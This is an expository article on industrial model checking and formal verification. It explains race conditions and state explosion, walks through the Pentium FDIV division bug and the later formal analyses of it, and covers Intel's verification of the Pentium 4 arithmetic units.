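# Industrial model checking that found design bugs testing had missed

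## Why tests miss rare orderings of events, and how model checking finds them

Model checking is an automated way to look for errors in the design of a computer system. An engineer writes a precise description of the design (the model) and a rule that the design must always obey. A program, the model checker, then examines every situation the model can reach and reports any that breaks the rule. Model checking is one form of formal verification, the use of mathematics, usually by machine, to establish that a design meets a stated specification. A specification states precisely a system's design, the properties it must have, or both. Engineers at Intel, Microsoft and Amazon have applied such methods to designs that had already passed reviews and long runs of tests, and still found errors, including one in an Amazon database that takes at least 35 steps to bring about.

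Many of these errors appear only when several processors, programs or servers are working on shared data at once and their actions happen in one unusual order.

### A counter that loses an update

The chapter *Concurrency* in an operating systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021) shows the problem with a small program. The program starts two threads, which are separate streams of instructions that share memory. Each thread adds one to a shared counter ten million times, so the counter should end at 20,000,000. Sometimes it does, but on two other runs it ended at 19,345,221 and 19,221,041.

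The processor carries out "add one" as three instructions: read the counter into a private register, add one to the register, and write the result back. Suppose the counter is 50. The first thread reads 50 and computes 51, but the operating system interrupts it before it can write the result. The second thread then reads 50, computes 51 and writes 51. When the first thread resumes, it also writes 51, so the counter has gone up by only one after two increments.

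In a simpler version of this program, two processes each increment the counter once, starting from 0. This version illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A process is any activity that runs alongside others. Each of the three instructions is an atomic step, meaning that in the model nothing else can happen partway through it. The state is the value of every variable at one moment, here the counter, the two registers, and how far each process has got. An interleaving is one order in which the steps of the processes happen, and a race condition is an error that appears only under some interleavings.

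An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, such as "when both processes have finished, the counter holds 2." Invariants are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as both processes finishing. If a property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample trace, which lists the steps from a starting state to the violation.

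The six steps can interleave in 20 ways. Only two give the right answer, the ones in which one process finishes before the other begins. A real scheduler does not choose evenly among these orderings. It tends to let a thread run for a long stretch at a time, so a test with a single increment per thread would nearly always hit one of the two harmless orderings and miss the bug.

Repeating a test many times can still miss a rare ordering. In *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues describe a Microsoft library whose nightly tests repeated each scenario hundreds to millions of times. One test failed after many months without a failure. When the researchers isolated it and ran it again under the ordinary scheduler, it passed every time. They then ran it under their tool CHESS, which controls the scheduling and makes each run follow a different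 interleaving. In just over twenty seconds, after 6,737 interleavings, CHESS reached a deadlock, in which no thread can proceed. The deadlock required one worker to lose the processor just after registering for a set of tasks, and another to lose it partway through cancelling them. CHESS runs the real program instead of a model, but like the model checkers described below, it avoids spending time on orderings it has already tried.

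### Counting orderings, counting states

Trying every ordering soon becomes impractical. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, because each interleaving is a choice of which 10 of the 20 time slots belong to the first process. A third process of ten steps raises the number to 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion. Trying them all at a million orderings a second would take 64 days.

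Suppose the state depends only on how far each process has got. Each process can be in 11 positions, from "not started" to "finished". Two processes together have 11 × 11 = 121 states, and three have 1,331.

A model checker can explore distinct states instead of every ordering because what a system can do next depends on its present state, not on how it got there. If a thousand histories lead to the same state, they all have the same possible futures, so the checker needs to explore those futures only once. A tester who runs one ordering after another goes through the shared futures again each time.

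Shared variables reduce this gain, because two histories that leave the processes at the same positions may leave different values in the variables. In the counter example, positions alone would give 4 × 4 = 16 states, and the counter and registers raise that to 22. In the extreme case, if every step also appended its process's name to a shared log, every complete ordering would end in a different state, and two ten-step processes would have 184,756 final states instead of one.

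Even without shared variables, the number of states multiplies with each process added. Ten processes of ten steps each have 11¹⁰ states together, about 26 billion. This growth is called the state explosion problem. In general, *n* processes with *m* states each may have *mⁿ* states together, and an *n*-bit counter has 2ⁿ (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, 2009). On standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid the problem in the worst case.

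### The search, step by step

The plainest way to visit every state is breadth-first search. Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe the version in their model checker, TLC, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Put every starting state in a queue, and also in a record of states already seen.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and work out every state that a single step can produce from it.
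3. Ignore any that the record already holds. Check the invariant in each new one, enter it in the record with a pointer to the state it came from, and add it to the back of the queue.
4. Go back to step 2, until the queue is empty or the invariant fails.

If the queue empties, the invariant holds in every reachable state. If the invariant fails, the checker follows the pointers back to a starting state and prints the path. On the counter example, the search finds one state at distance zero, then two that are one step away, then three, four, five, four and three, which makes 22. The violation turns up in the last group. If the checker always tries the first process before the second, it returns this trace:

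| Step | Action | First register | Second register | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | First process reads | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | First process adds one | 1 | – | 0 |
| 3 | Second process reads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | First process writes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Second process adds one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Second process writes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The queue ensures that no shorter trace exists. States one step from the start enter it before any state two steps away, and so on outward. The TLA+ project's tutorial *Model-Checking Safety Properties* compares the search to a ripple spreading in a pond. The checker therefore first reaches each state by a shortest route. In the counter example, every violation takes six steps, so the search order doesn't affect the trace length. But in a model whose processes loop forever, a search in a different order might produce a trace with thousands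 of irrelevant steps before the bad state, and an engineer would have to read them all.

Yu and colleagues guaranteed a shortest trace only when TLC runs a single worker thread, because parallel threads can get slightly out of order. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. A finite list of steps cannot show that it never does, so the counterexample is a path ending in a loop that the system can repeat forever. The TLA+ project's *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough* says that TLC does not find the shortest such path by default.

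### When there are too many states to list

Much of the research since the 1980s has focused on state explosion. One approach is to represent whole sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing each state. For example, the short formula "the first bit is 0" describes half the states of a 100-bit machine. A symbolic model checker takes a formula for the states reached so far, computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step, and repeats this until it finds no new states. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realized that binary decision diagrams, a compact standard form for such formulas, made this practical. According to Clarke and colleagues, the method handled examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised that to more than 10¹²⁰.

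Bounded model checking asks a narrower question: can the system break the rule within *k* steps? Write *I* for the formula that describes the starting states, *R* for the one that links each state to its possible successors, and *P* for the invariant. A violation after exactly *k* steps exists if some choice of states satisfies

*I*(s₀) ∧ *R*(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ *R*(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬*P*(sₖ).

Bounded model checking can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to search for a counterexample up to a fixed number of steps long. The values it finds describe each step of the counterexample. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory elements) in which the solver found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. If the solver finds nothing, a longer counterexample may still exist, so bounded checking is better at finding bugs than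 at ruling them out.

Engineers also make the system smaller. A design for any number of processors with message queues of any length has infinitely many states, so TLC cannot check them all. The user instead picks an instance, say three processors and at most three messages per queue, and TLC searches all of its states, though the result proves nothing about four processors.

Some evidence suggests that checking small instances catches most of the bugs that matter. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, examined 200 such bugs and found that one or two threads are enough to trigger 98.5% of them, though more than a quarter also need a hardware interrupt at the right moment. *Learning from mistakes*, an earlier study of concurrency bugs, reports that enforcing a particular order among at most four memory accesses reliably triggers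 about 92% of its cases. Both samples contain only bugs that had already been found, and bugs that need many threads or memory accesses are probably harder to find, so the true shares may be lower. Even bugs that need only a few can last for years. The kernel bugs in the 2026 study survived for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for typical kernel bugs.

### Neighbouring methods

Testing runs the actual system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases, and a pass covers only those cases. Model checking covers every case, but it checks a model rather than the system itself. *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007) describes a chain from the actual requirements to a mathematical specification, then to a mathematical model, then to the actual system. Formal verification establishes the middle link by showing that the model meets the specification. It does not show that the specification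 captures what people wanted or that the model resembles the real system.

The other formal methods that appear in the industrial cases differ mainly in how much they can express and how much they automate. Equivalence checking compares two descriptions of the same hardware, typically the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a chip's logic, and the circuit that a design tool produced from it. It cannot detect a mistake that both contain. Symbolic simulation runs a circuit with symbols in place of some of the zeros and ones, so a single run gives the output for all the inputs those symbols stand for. In theorem proving, a person builds a mathematical proof and a machine checks it. This method can deal with infinite systems and with designs of every size at once, but it takes a lot of expert labour. In *An Industrially Effective Environment for Formal Hardware Verification*,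 Seger, Jones and colleagues describe a system developed at Intel that combines several of these methods, because the automatic ones alone could handle only small fragments of a design. They add that most of the bugs found in such work are in the verification itself, for instance in a wrongly written specification. An engineer therefore still has to decide whether a counterexample comes from a fault in the design or in the description of it.

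### Origins and tools

Until about 1980, verifying a program meant writing a proof by hand, and for large programs the proofs were too hard to construct. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, proposed searching a finite graph of states instead. They stated the rules a program must follow in temporal logic, a notation for claims such as "always" and "eventually", which Amir Pnueli had suggested for concurrent programs. Emerson recalls that the idea first met mostly confusion and disinterest, and that many people felt it could not work in practice. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for this work. Gerard Holzmann of Bell Labs took a more practical approach, writing programs in the early 1980s that searched communication protocols for errors. These programs grew into SPIN. *The Model Checker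 SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes the tool, whose users model processes and the messages between them in a language called Promela. SPIN searches depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before backing up, and it saves work by skipping orderings of independent steps that make no difference to the property under test.

TLA+ is a mathematical language for specifying concurrent systems, designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The core of a TLA+ specification is two formulas. One describes the starting states, and the other relates the values of the variables before a step to their values after it. TLC is the model checker for TLA+. PlusCal is a companion language that looks like the pseudo-code programmers already write, and a translator turns it into TLA+. Labels in PlusCal mark where each atomic step begins, and misplacing them can hide a bug. If an engineer put the whole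 increment of the counter under one label, the increment would be indivisible in the model. TLC would then correctly report that the model never loses an update, even though the real program still does.

### Which errors a search of the design can find

The lost update is a design error if the design specifies "read, add, write" without a lock to keep the other process out. Every programmer who follows that design will reproduce the fault, and a reviewer who compares the code with the design will find that they agree. If the design calls for a lock and the programmer forgets it, the lost update is a coding error. A model checker working on the design finds the design error but misses the coding error. TLC's builders aimed it at designs one or two levels above the RTL, and Holzmann wanted SPIN's models to contain design choices but no implementation detail, so neither tool shows whether the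 finished product matches the design.

Failures can also be rare because few inputs trigger them. Musuvathi and colleagues separate uncertainty due to interleaving from uncertainty due to input, the values a program receives from outside. The Pentium division bug of 1994 depended on input. A single instruction returned slightly wrong quotients for a few pairs of numbers. Anyone who knew such a pair could reproduce the error at will, whereas the lost update may vanish when the same program runs again on the same data. Testing missed the bad pairs because they were scarce and two 64-bit numbers can form 2¹²⁸ pairs, far too many to try.

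Merging histories does not help with this kind of error, because the difficulty arises within a single step. Formulas that represent many inputs at once help up to a point, but the binary decision diagram for the middle bit of a multiplier's output grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the variable order. The natural specification of division is also about real numbers rather than strings of bits, so, as Harrison explains, at least part of the proof has to be done in a theorem prover.

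## The Pentium division bug of 1994

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a new division circuit, twice as fast as the one in the earlier 486. The circuit took each digit of the quotient from a table, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. As a result, about one random pair of numbers in nine billion produced a slightly wrong quotient, without any warning. Engineers call the fault the FDIV bug, after the chip's floating-point division instruction. It cost Intel $475 million and prompted a burst of research on verifying arithmetic circuits.

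### Division in base 4

Each step of long division picks a digit of the quotient, subtracts that multiple of the divisor, and shifts the remainder one place to the left. In the school version, every digit must be exactly right. SRT division, which Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher devised independently in the late 1950s, allows negative digits, so if one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit after it can correct the error, just as 3 × 10 − 1 equals 29.

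The Pentium works in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so each step yields two bits of the quotient. Let *d* be the divisor, *pₖ* the remainder before a step and *qₖ* the digit chosen, with dividend and divisor both scaled to lie between 1 and 2. Each step computes

*pₖ₊₁* = 4(*pₖ* − *qₖd*).

Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that the method works only while the remainder stays between −8/3 *d* and 8/3 *d*. If every remaining digit were 2, they would account for *d*(2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …) = 8/3 *d*, so no sequence of digits can make up a larger remainder. A digit *q* is safe if *pₖ* lies within 2/3 *d* of *qd*, because multiplying the difference by 4 then gives at most 8/3 *d*. The digit 2 is safe from 4/3 *d* to 8/3 *d*, and 1 is safe from 1/3 *d* to 5/3 *d*. Either digit works where the two ranges overlap.

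The overlap lets the chip choose digits from a rough estimate, but the chip still cannot recover from an unsafe digit. When the remainder is just below 8/3 *d*, the only safe digit is 2. Choosing 0 would make the next remainder nearly 32/3 *d*, four times the limit.

The rough estimate uses four bits of the divisor and seven bits of the remainder, which gives a table of 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells. Each column covers a divisor range of 1/16, and each row covers a remainder range of 1/8. The divider should never read cells beyond the 8/3 limit, and Intel's engineers left them at 0.

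The circuit that does the subtraction also complicates the table lookup. Passing carries along a 64-bit number is slow, so this circuit, a carry-save adder, stores the carries in a second word. The true remainder is the sum of the two words, but the chip adds only the top seven bits of each to find the row. Dropping the lower bits can lose almost 2/8, so the chip sometimes reads the row below the right one, and a correct table has to allow for that.

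### A division that fails

Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at another company, worked out the Pentium's division method from a list of numbers it divided wrongly. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, gave an example that anyone could try. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835, but Coe's Pentium returned 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

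After scaling, the dividend is about 1.00037 and the divisor about 1.4999995, so the limit 8/3 *d* is just under 4. The division goes as follows:

| Step | Remainder | Digit from the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 0 (should be 2) |

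At step 7 the remainder belongs in a row whose digit is 0, but the dropped bits move the lookup one row down, to a −1. That digit is also safe, but only barely, and it makes the next remainder almost reach the limit. At step 8 the correct cell is one of the five faulty ones, but the dropped bits make the chip read the 2 below it instead, so it avoids the fault until step 9, when it reads the faulty cell.

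With a quotient digit of 2, the next remainder would have been 3.77. With a 0, it is 15.77, but the register holds only numbers from −8 to 8, so the value wraps round to −0.23. Because that is an acceptable remainder, the chip continues the division with the wrong number.

The wrap removes 16 from the shifted remainder, which is equivalent to removing 4 before the shift. The initial scaling divided the dividend by 2²², and by then eight shifts have multiplied the remainder by 4⁸, so the loss in the original units is 4 × 2²² / 4⁸ = 256, exactly the error Coe saw. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) found the same loss of 4 for four of the five faulty cells and a loss of 3 for the other.

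### Why so few divisions reach the faulty cells

Divisions rarely reach the faulty cells, which kept the bug from showing up almost at once. Edelman proved that a division can enter a faulty cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if it came to that cell from the very top of the −1 or −2 region. Coe's example takes this route in steps 7 to 9. Each move requires the dropped bits to be nearly all ones in both the sum word and the carry word. Working backwards through the additions, Edelman confirmed Coe and Peter Tang's earlier result that the fifth to tenth bits of the divisor after the binary point must all be ones. The divisor 3,145,727 meets this condition because it is one less than 3 × 2²⁰, so in binary it is 10 followed by twenty ones.

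The chain also takes several steps to build up, so no division can fail before its ninth step. The first eight digits of the quotient are therefore always right, and for numbers between 1 and 2 the quotient is never off by more than 0.00005.

The errors were rare partly by luck. Ken Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error*, simulated the divider and found that Intel's table happens to use the larger digit wherever two are safe. The larger digit subtracts more, which moves remainders away from the top edge. Without this, Shirriff estimates, perhaps one division in a thousand would have failed, and Intel would have noticed before selling any chips.

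### Accounts of the cause

In a November 1994 white paper, Intel attributed the bug to a script that left out a few entries when it loaded the table into the hardware. Intel said its engineers had computed the table itself correctly.

Shirriff doubts this explanation. He examined a faulty and a corrected Pentium under a microscope and reconstructed both tables from the transistors that encode them. The faulty table is missing 16 entries that should be 2, though division never reaches 11 of them in practice. The upper edge of its region of 2s closely follows a straight line, the 8/3 *d* limit lowered by 1/8. Because the chip may read one row too low, a designer has to lower some of the table's boundary lines by 1/8, but not this one. It looks as if somebody lowered it along with the others. A copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly the cells between the correct line and the lowered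 one. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was really the program that computed the table.

Pratt had raised the same possibility in 1995 without seeing inside the chip. The mistake was also easy to make. Bryant (1996) points out in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* that David Goldberg's table in a computer architecture textbook contains the same basic error.

Robert Colwell, the architect of the later Pentium Pro, gives a different account in his book *The Pentium Chronicles*. He says that the Pentium first used the 486's lookup table and that managers then pressed the engineers to shrink it. According to Colwell, the engineers had a faulty proof that the smaller table would work, and the testers trusted it. Shirriff objects that the 486 divided one bit at a time and had no such table. The faulty Pentium also left eight rows of the table's circuitry unused, which an engineer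 short of space could have deleted. Colwell also worked in Oregon, while the Pentium team was in California. The circuitry is evidence against Colwell's explanation of why the engineers needed a proof, but it cannot settle whether anyone at Intel relied on a faulty one.

The Pentium had a circuit that tested this table by reading every entry and computing a checksum. The test would have exposed a manufacturing defect, but the faulty chips passed because their tables matched Intel's design.

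Intel corrected the chip by filling every unused table cell with 2. This removed the jagged upper edge, and the new table needed about a third fewer rows of circuitry than the faulty one.

### Discovery and recall

Intel's testers found the bug in mid-1994. Accounts date the discovery to May, June or just the summer, and Shirriff thinks more than one person may have found it. Intel corrected the design for future chips but did not tell anyone outside the company.

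Meanwhile, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. According to *Intel*, a history of the company's chips, his sums became inconsistent in June, after he added Pentiums to his group of computers. By 19 October he had ruled out every cause but the processor. Three Pentiums miscalculated 1/824,633,702,441, which older machines calculated correctly. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and colleagues. One of them forwarded the message, and it eventually reached an online forum.

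Intel at first offered replacement chips only to customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy. That angered users far more than the bug had. CNN reported the story on 22 November, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip and took a charge of $475 million.

Intel and IBM gave very different estimates of how often the bug would affect a spreadsheet user. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* describes both calculations. Intel assumed 1,000 divisions of random numbers a day and arrived at one error in 27,000 years. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, with numbers that trigger the bug once in 100 million divisions instead of once in nine billion, and arrived at one error every 24 days.

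Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions, and IBM's case was weak on this point. Recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and as Gwennap remarks, hardly anyone keeps a spreadsheet calculating for 15 minutes a day. IBM also made processors that competed with Intel's.

IBM's better point was that people do not divide random numbers. They type 0.333333 for a third, and subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 on a computer can give a result slightly below 3, with a long run of ones in binary. Coe estimated that divisors just under 3 fail about once in 200,000 divisions. Pratt took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another. Roughly one division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth. Shirriff calls such examples contrived and knows of nobody but Nicely who noticed the bug in real work. He is probably right about ordinary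 users, but the "one in nine billion" figure assumes random numbers, and the rate in use depends on which numbers people divide.

### How long a random test would have taken

Whether testing could have found the bug depends on how fast the tests could run, though people sometimes cite it as one that testing could never have found. Coe gives 39 clock cycles for a Pentium division at the highest precision, so nine billion divisions take roughly 3.5 × 10¹¹ cycles. Koe's *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium* gives the speeds Intel's engineers had before there was a chip: tens of cycles a second for simulation in software, and 300,000 for emulation, in which racks of reprogrammable hardware imitate the design. The first Pentiums ran at 60 and 66 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel released its first Pentium chip on this day 33 years ago*.

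| Platform | Cycles per second | Time for nine billion divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | 30 (assumed) | about 370 years |
| Emulation | 300,000 | 13.5 days |
| First Pentium chips | 66 million | 89 minutes |

Nine billion random divisions would have about a 63% chance of hitting the bug, and three times as many would have a 95% chance. A real chip could run them in an afternoon. After the news broke, a programmer named Andreas Kaiser ran roughly this experiment. His 90 MHz Pentium computed the reciprocals of some 25 billion random numbers, and 23 came out wrong. According to Coe, in *Undocumented Corner*, the run took a day.

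So random testing could not have found the bug in software simulation, but it could have found it in a few weeks of emulation, and very easily on the first chips. Koe reports that Intel ran trillions of cycles before it had silicon, several times what nine billion divisions need. Intel's engineers used them to boot operating systems and run applications, which tests many things but little division. Random testing also needs correct answers to compare with, and the engineers could have got them from a 486, which divides by a different method.

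Testing well-chosen numbers would have found the bug faster still. At Coe's estimated failure rate for divisors just under 3, even a software simulation would have needed only about three days on average. Coe identified those divisors only by studying the failures, but a tester could have found similar ones by reasoning about the division method. William Kahan, a specialist in computer arithmetic, wrote a test for SRT dividers that concentrates on numbers near the table's boundaries. Pratt warns that engineers who design tests by hand will not write one for a table cell they believe no division can reach.

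### The formal analyses of 1995 and 1996

A formal check could have found the error without a chip and without guessing which numbers to try. Randal Bryant, who had made binary decision diagrams (BDDs) a practical tool, suggested this online during the affair, but others were sceptical. He tried it and reported the result in *Verifying SRT Dividers with BDDs* (Bryant, 1995).

The diagrams for a complete divider, like those for a multiplier, grow too large, so Bryant checked a single step. If the remainder is between −8/3 *d* and 8/3 *d* before the step, it must be within those limits afterwards, and the new remainder must equal 4(*pₖ* − *qₖd*). If every step meets these requirements and the first remainder is within the limits, the whole division is correct by induction. Bryant turned these requirements into a "checker" circuit of about 4,300 logic gates, attached it to a divider step of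 about 1,100, and had the program compare them for all values of the divisor and remainder at once. The check took ten minutes on a workstation. It succeeded with a correct table and failed when he changed the five entries to 0. He then removed the table and had the program work out which digits each cell could hold. The five faulty cells could hold only 2.

Bryant did not have Intel's circuit, so he built his own from Coe's reconstruction, leaving out exponents and rounding. He also had no reliable way to verify the checker, which was four times the size of the circuit it checked. The method is stricter than necessary because it covers every remainder within the limits, including some that no real division produces. It would therefore have flagged the 11 harmless missing entries as well as the five harmful ones, though an engineer would probably have been glad to correct them all. Bryant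 estimated the cost at one month of one person's work, or under $20,000, but conceded that this is easy to say in hindsight.

Clarke and Zhao (1995), in *Word Level Symbolic Model Checking*, covered a complete division, including the controller that starts the circuit, repeats the step and stops it. They used a variant of binary decision diagrams for functions whose values are whole numbers instead of just 0 or 1, so users could write properties as equations and inequalities between numbers. Their model checker proved that the remainder stays within the 8/3 limits and that, once the shifts are taken into account, the quotient so far times the divisor, plus the remainder, always equals the dividend. The model was of a circuit similar to the Pentium's and had more than 600 state variables. The method worked only for exact values, because rounding would probably have made the diagrams too large.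 Clarke, Khaira and Zhao (1996), in *Word level model checking*, presented the approach as a way to avoid the Pentium error.

Two groups applied theorem provers to SRT division in 1996. Clarke's group described a Pentium-like divider as algebraic relations between real numbers, and the prover Analytica completed the proof automatically. Harald Rueß, Natarajan Shankar and Mandayam Srivas used the prover PVS to establish the general theory for any base, then checked a base-4 circuit and its table against it, for numbers of any finite length. These proofs cover more cases than Bryant's check, but they start from a more abstract description of the circuit, so someone must also check that the gates match it. *Proof Engineering in the Large*, by Kaivola and Kohatsu, describes how Intel later combined the two approaches on the Pentium 4's divider, using theorem proving for the overall argument and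 model checking for the low-level steps.

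## Formal verification at Intel from the Pentium 4 to the Core i7

Intel was funding research on formal verification before anyone found the division bug. According to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, supported academic work by Clarke, Bryant and Carl-Johan Seger from 1990 to 1994. This work included word-level model checking, the method that Clarke and Zhao later applied to a divider. In early 1995, around the time of the $475 million charge, Intel set up its own formal verification research group and hired Zhao.

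The group began with the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor, checking properties of individual blocks in its floating-point unit in 1995 and 1996. In 1997 a bug was found in the chip's FIST instruction, which converts a floating-point number to an integer and stores it. By the end of 1998 the group had verified the complete floating-point unit, with a machine-checked argument that the results for the separate parts together imply correct arithmetic. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes this work as essentially a one-off research project. The Pentium 4 was the first processor on which the product team did such work itself.

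Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, date Intel's focus on verifying arithmetic to the 1994 bug, and the timing supports this. But the bug did not create the methods, and production use began only in 1999. Bentley, in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, writes that Intel also adopted them on a large scale because the field had matured enough. The bug probably explains why Intel hired its own researchers so quickly and set them to work on arithmetic, but how soon a product team could use the results depended more on the tools. The financial argument also grew stronger as Intel sold more chips. O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug would by then have cost $12 billion because of the higher sales volume.

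### How Intel found the Pentium 4's bugs

The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL code, almost none of it taken from earlier designs. Formally verifying all of it was far beyond the tools of the time. Bentley's team concentrated on the floating-point units and the instruction decoder, because bugs in these areas had reached customers before.

Intel's engineers recorded 7,855 logic bugs before tape-out, the point at which a design goes to the factory. Bentley breaks them down by how the engineers found them:

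| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Simulating one cluster (a major component of the chip) | 3,411 |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 |
| Reading the code | 1,554 |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and minor categories | 492 |

Formal verification found just over 100 of the last group, or a little more than 1% of the total. Most of the bugs did not require formal verification. When Intel studied their causes, the largest categories were typing and copying errors and other carelessness (12.7%) and misunderstandings between engineers (11.4%). Special cases that a designer had failed to handle made up only 8%. Careless mistakes often cause failures that simulation quickly triggers.

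Bentley believed, however, that about 20 of the bugs would have escaped every other check Intel made before it had chips. Schubert, in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, counts 18 critical bugs of this kind. Both figures are judgements by Intel's own engineers. Tests on real chips would probably have caught some of the 20, at a higher cost.

A simulation of the whole chip ran at only 3 to 5 cycles a second on Pentium III computers. By tape-out, several thousand machines had together simulated 2.384 × 10¹¹ cycles, which a 1 GHz processor would run in about four minutes. (Bentley's paper gives two minutes, an arithmetical slip.) Intel also wrote a new suite of more than 12,000 tests, but to the engineers' surprise it exercised less than 10% of the paths through the microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out complicated instructions. The test writers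 had avoided slow events such as page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in memory. After the engineers changed the tests to include these events, they found several more bugs.

### Two bugs in the arithmetic

Bentley described two of the 20 bugs in detail and thought that either could also have escaped tests of the finished chip and led to another recall. One was in FADD, the addition instruction. For a specific combination of operands, the 72-bit adder wrongly signaled a carry out of its top bit.

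The other was in FMUL, the multiplication instruction, and concerned rounding. The exact product of two long numbers can have about twice as many bits as the chip keeps, so the chip drops the lowest ones. A "sticky bit" records whether any of the dropped bits was a 1. In the "round up" mode the chip must increase the result if it has dropped anything at all, so it relies on this bit. The Pentium 4 design set the sticky bit incorrectly for operands of the form

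*X* · 2ⁱ⁺¹⁵ + 2ⁱ and *Y* · 2ʲ⁺¹⁵ + 2ʲ, where *i* + *j* = 54,

and *X* and *Y* are any whole numbers that fit in the 68-bit range.

For example, if *i* = *j* = 27 and *X* = *Y* = 2²⁵, both operands are 2⁶⁷ + 2²⁷ and their product is 2¹³⁴ + 2⁹⁵ + 2⁵⁴. A 64-bit result has room for the first two terms but not the third, so the chip should drop the 2⁵⁴, set the sticky bit and round up. If the sticky bit stays at 0, the chip treats the product as exact and returns a result that is slightly too small.

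Bentley puts the chance of hitting such a pair with random operands at about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. Kaivola and Narasimhan report in *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier* that the chip could perform an extended-precision multiplication only every other clock cycle. At the launch speed of 1.5 GHz, a chip doing nothing but these multiplications would have taken about 21,000 years on average to hit the bug. Intel's pool of computers, which simulated 5 to 6 billion cycles a week, would have taken more than three billion years. A finished chip would have taken only about an hour and a half to hit the 1994 division bug.

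As with the division bug, the odds of hitting this bug with random operands make it seem harder to find than it was. Among operands that contain only two 1s, like those in the example, about one pair in ninety fits the pattern. A tester who thought to try such numbers in the "round up" mode would have hit the bug almost at once.

### Symbolic trajectory evaluation

Intel's arithmetic proofs use symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE), a form of symbolic simulation that Seger and Bryant developed. O'Leary illustrates it with a circuit that adds two bits. Ordinary simulation needs four runs to cover the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. STE instead takes the symbols *p* and *q* as inputs and computes a formula for each output: "*p* and *q*" for the carry, and "*p* or *q*, but not both" for the sum. The program compares these formulas with the ones in the specification, and if they agree, the circuit is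 correct for all four inputs. In larger circuits the formulas can grow too large to handle.

STE keeps the formulas small with an extra value, X, which means "unknown". "0 and X" is 0, because the unknown value makes no difference, while "1 and X" is X. The user puts symbols only on the signals that matter for the property and leaves the rest as X.

Bar Kama and Kaivola give the example of a small arithmetic unit that takes two cycles to produce a result. To verify its bitwise "or" operation, the user sets the control signals to the code for "or" and puts the symbols *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, … on the data inputs for one cycle. At all other times these inputs are X, meaning unknown. Two cycles later, the lowest bit of the result must be "*a*₀ or *b*₀", the next must be "*a*₁ or *b*₁", and so on. Because everything else is unknown, the proof holds whatever operations come before or after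 and whatever state the circuit starts in.

However, X loses information. "*a* or not *a*" is always 1, but STE evaluates "X or not X" as X. A correct circuit may therefore fail the check, and the user then has to replace some of the Xs with symbols or add an assumption. If the check succeeds, the property does hold under the stated assumptions.

Symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE), which Intel's engineers often call model checking, follows an operation for a fixed number of cycles from an arbitrary starting state, rather than searching the reachable states of a design. This suits arithmetic, where an operation enters a pipeline and its result comes out a known number of cycles later. STE cannot express a property with no time limit, such as "this unit never gets stuck".

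### Joining the pieces with a theorem prover

A single run of symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE) can't verify a whole multiplier because the binary decision diagrams grow too large. Intel's engineers therefore split the circuit into parts that STE could handle and used a theorem prover to show that the parts together multiply correctly.

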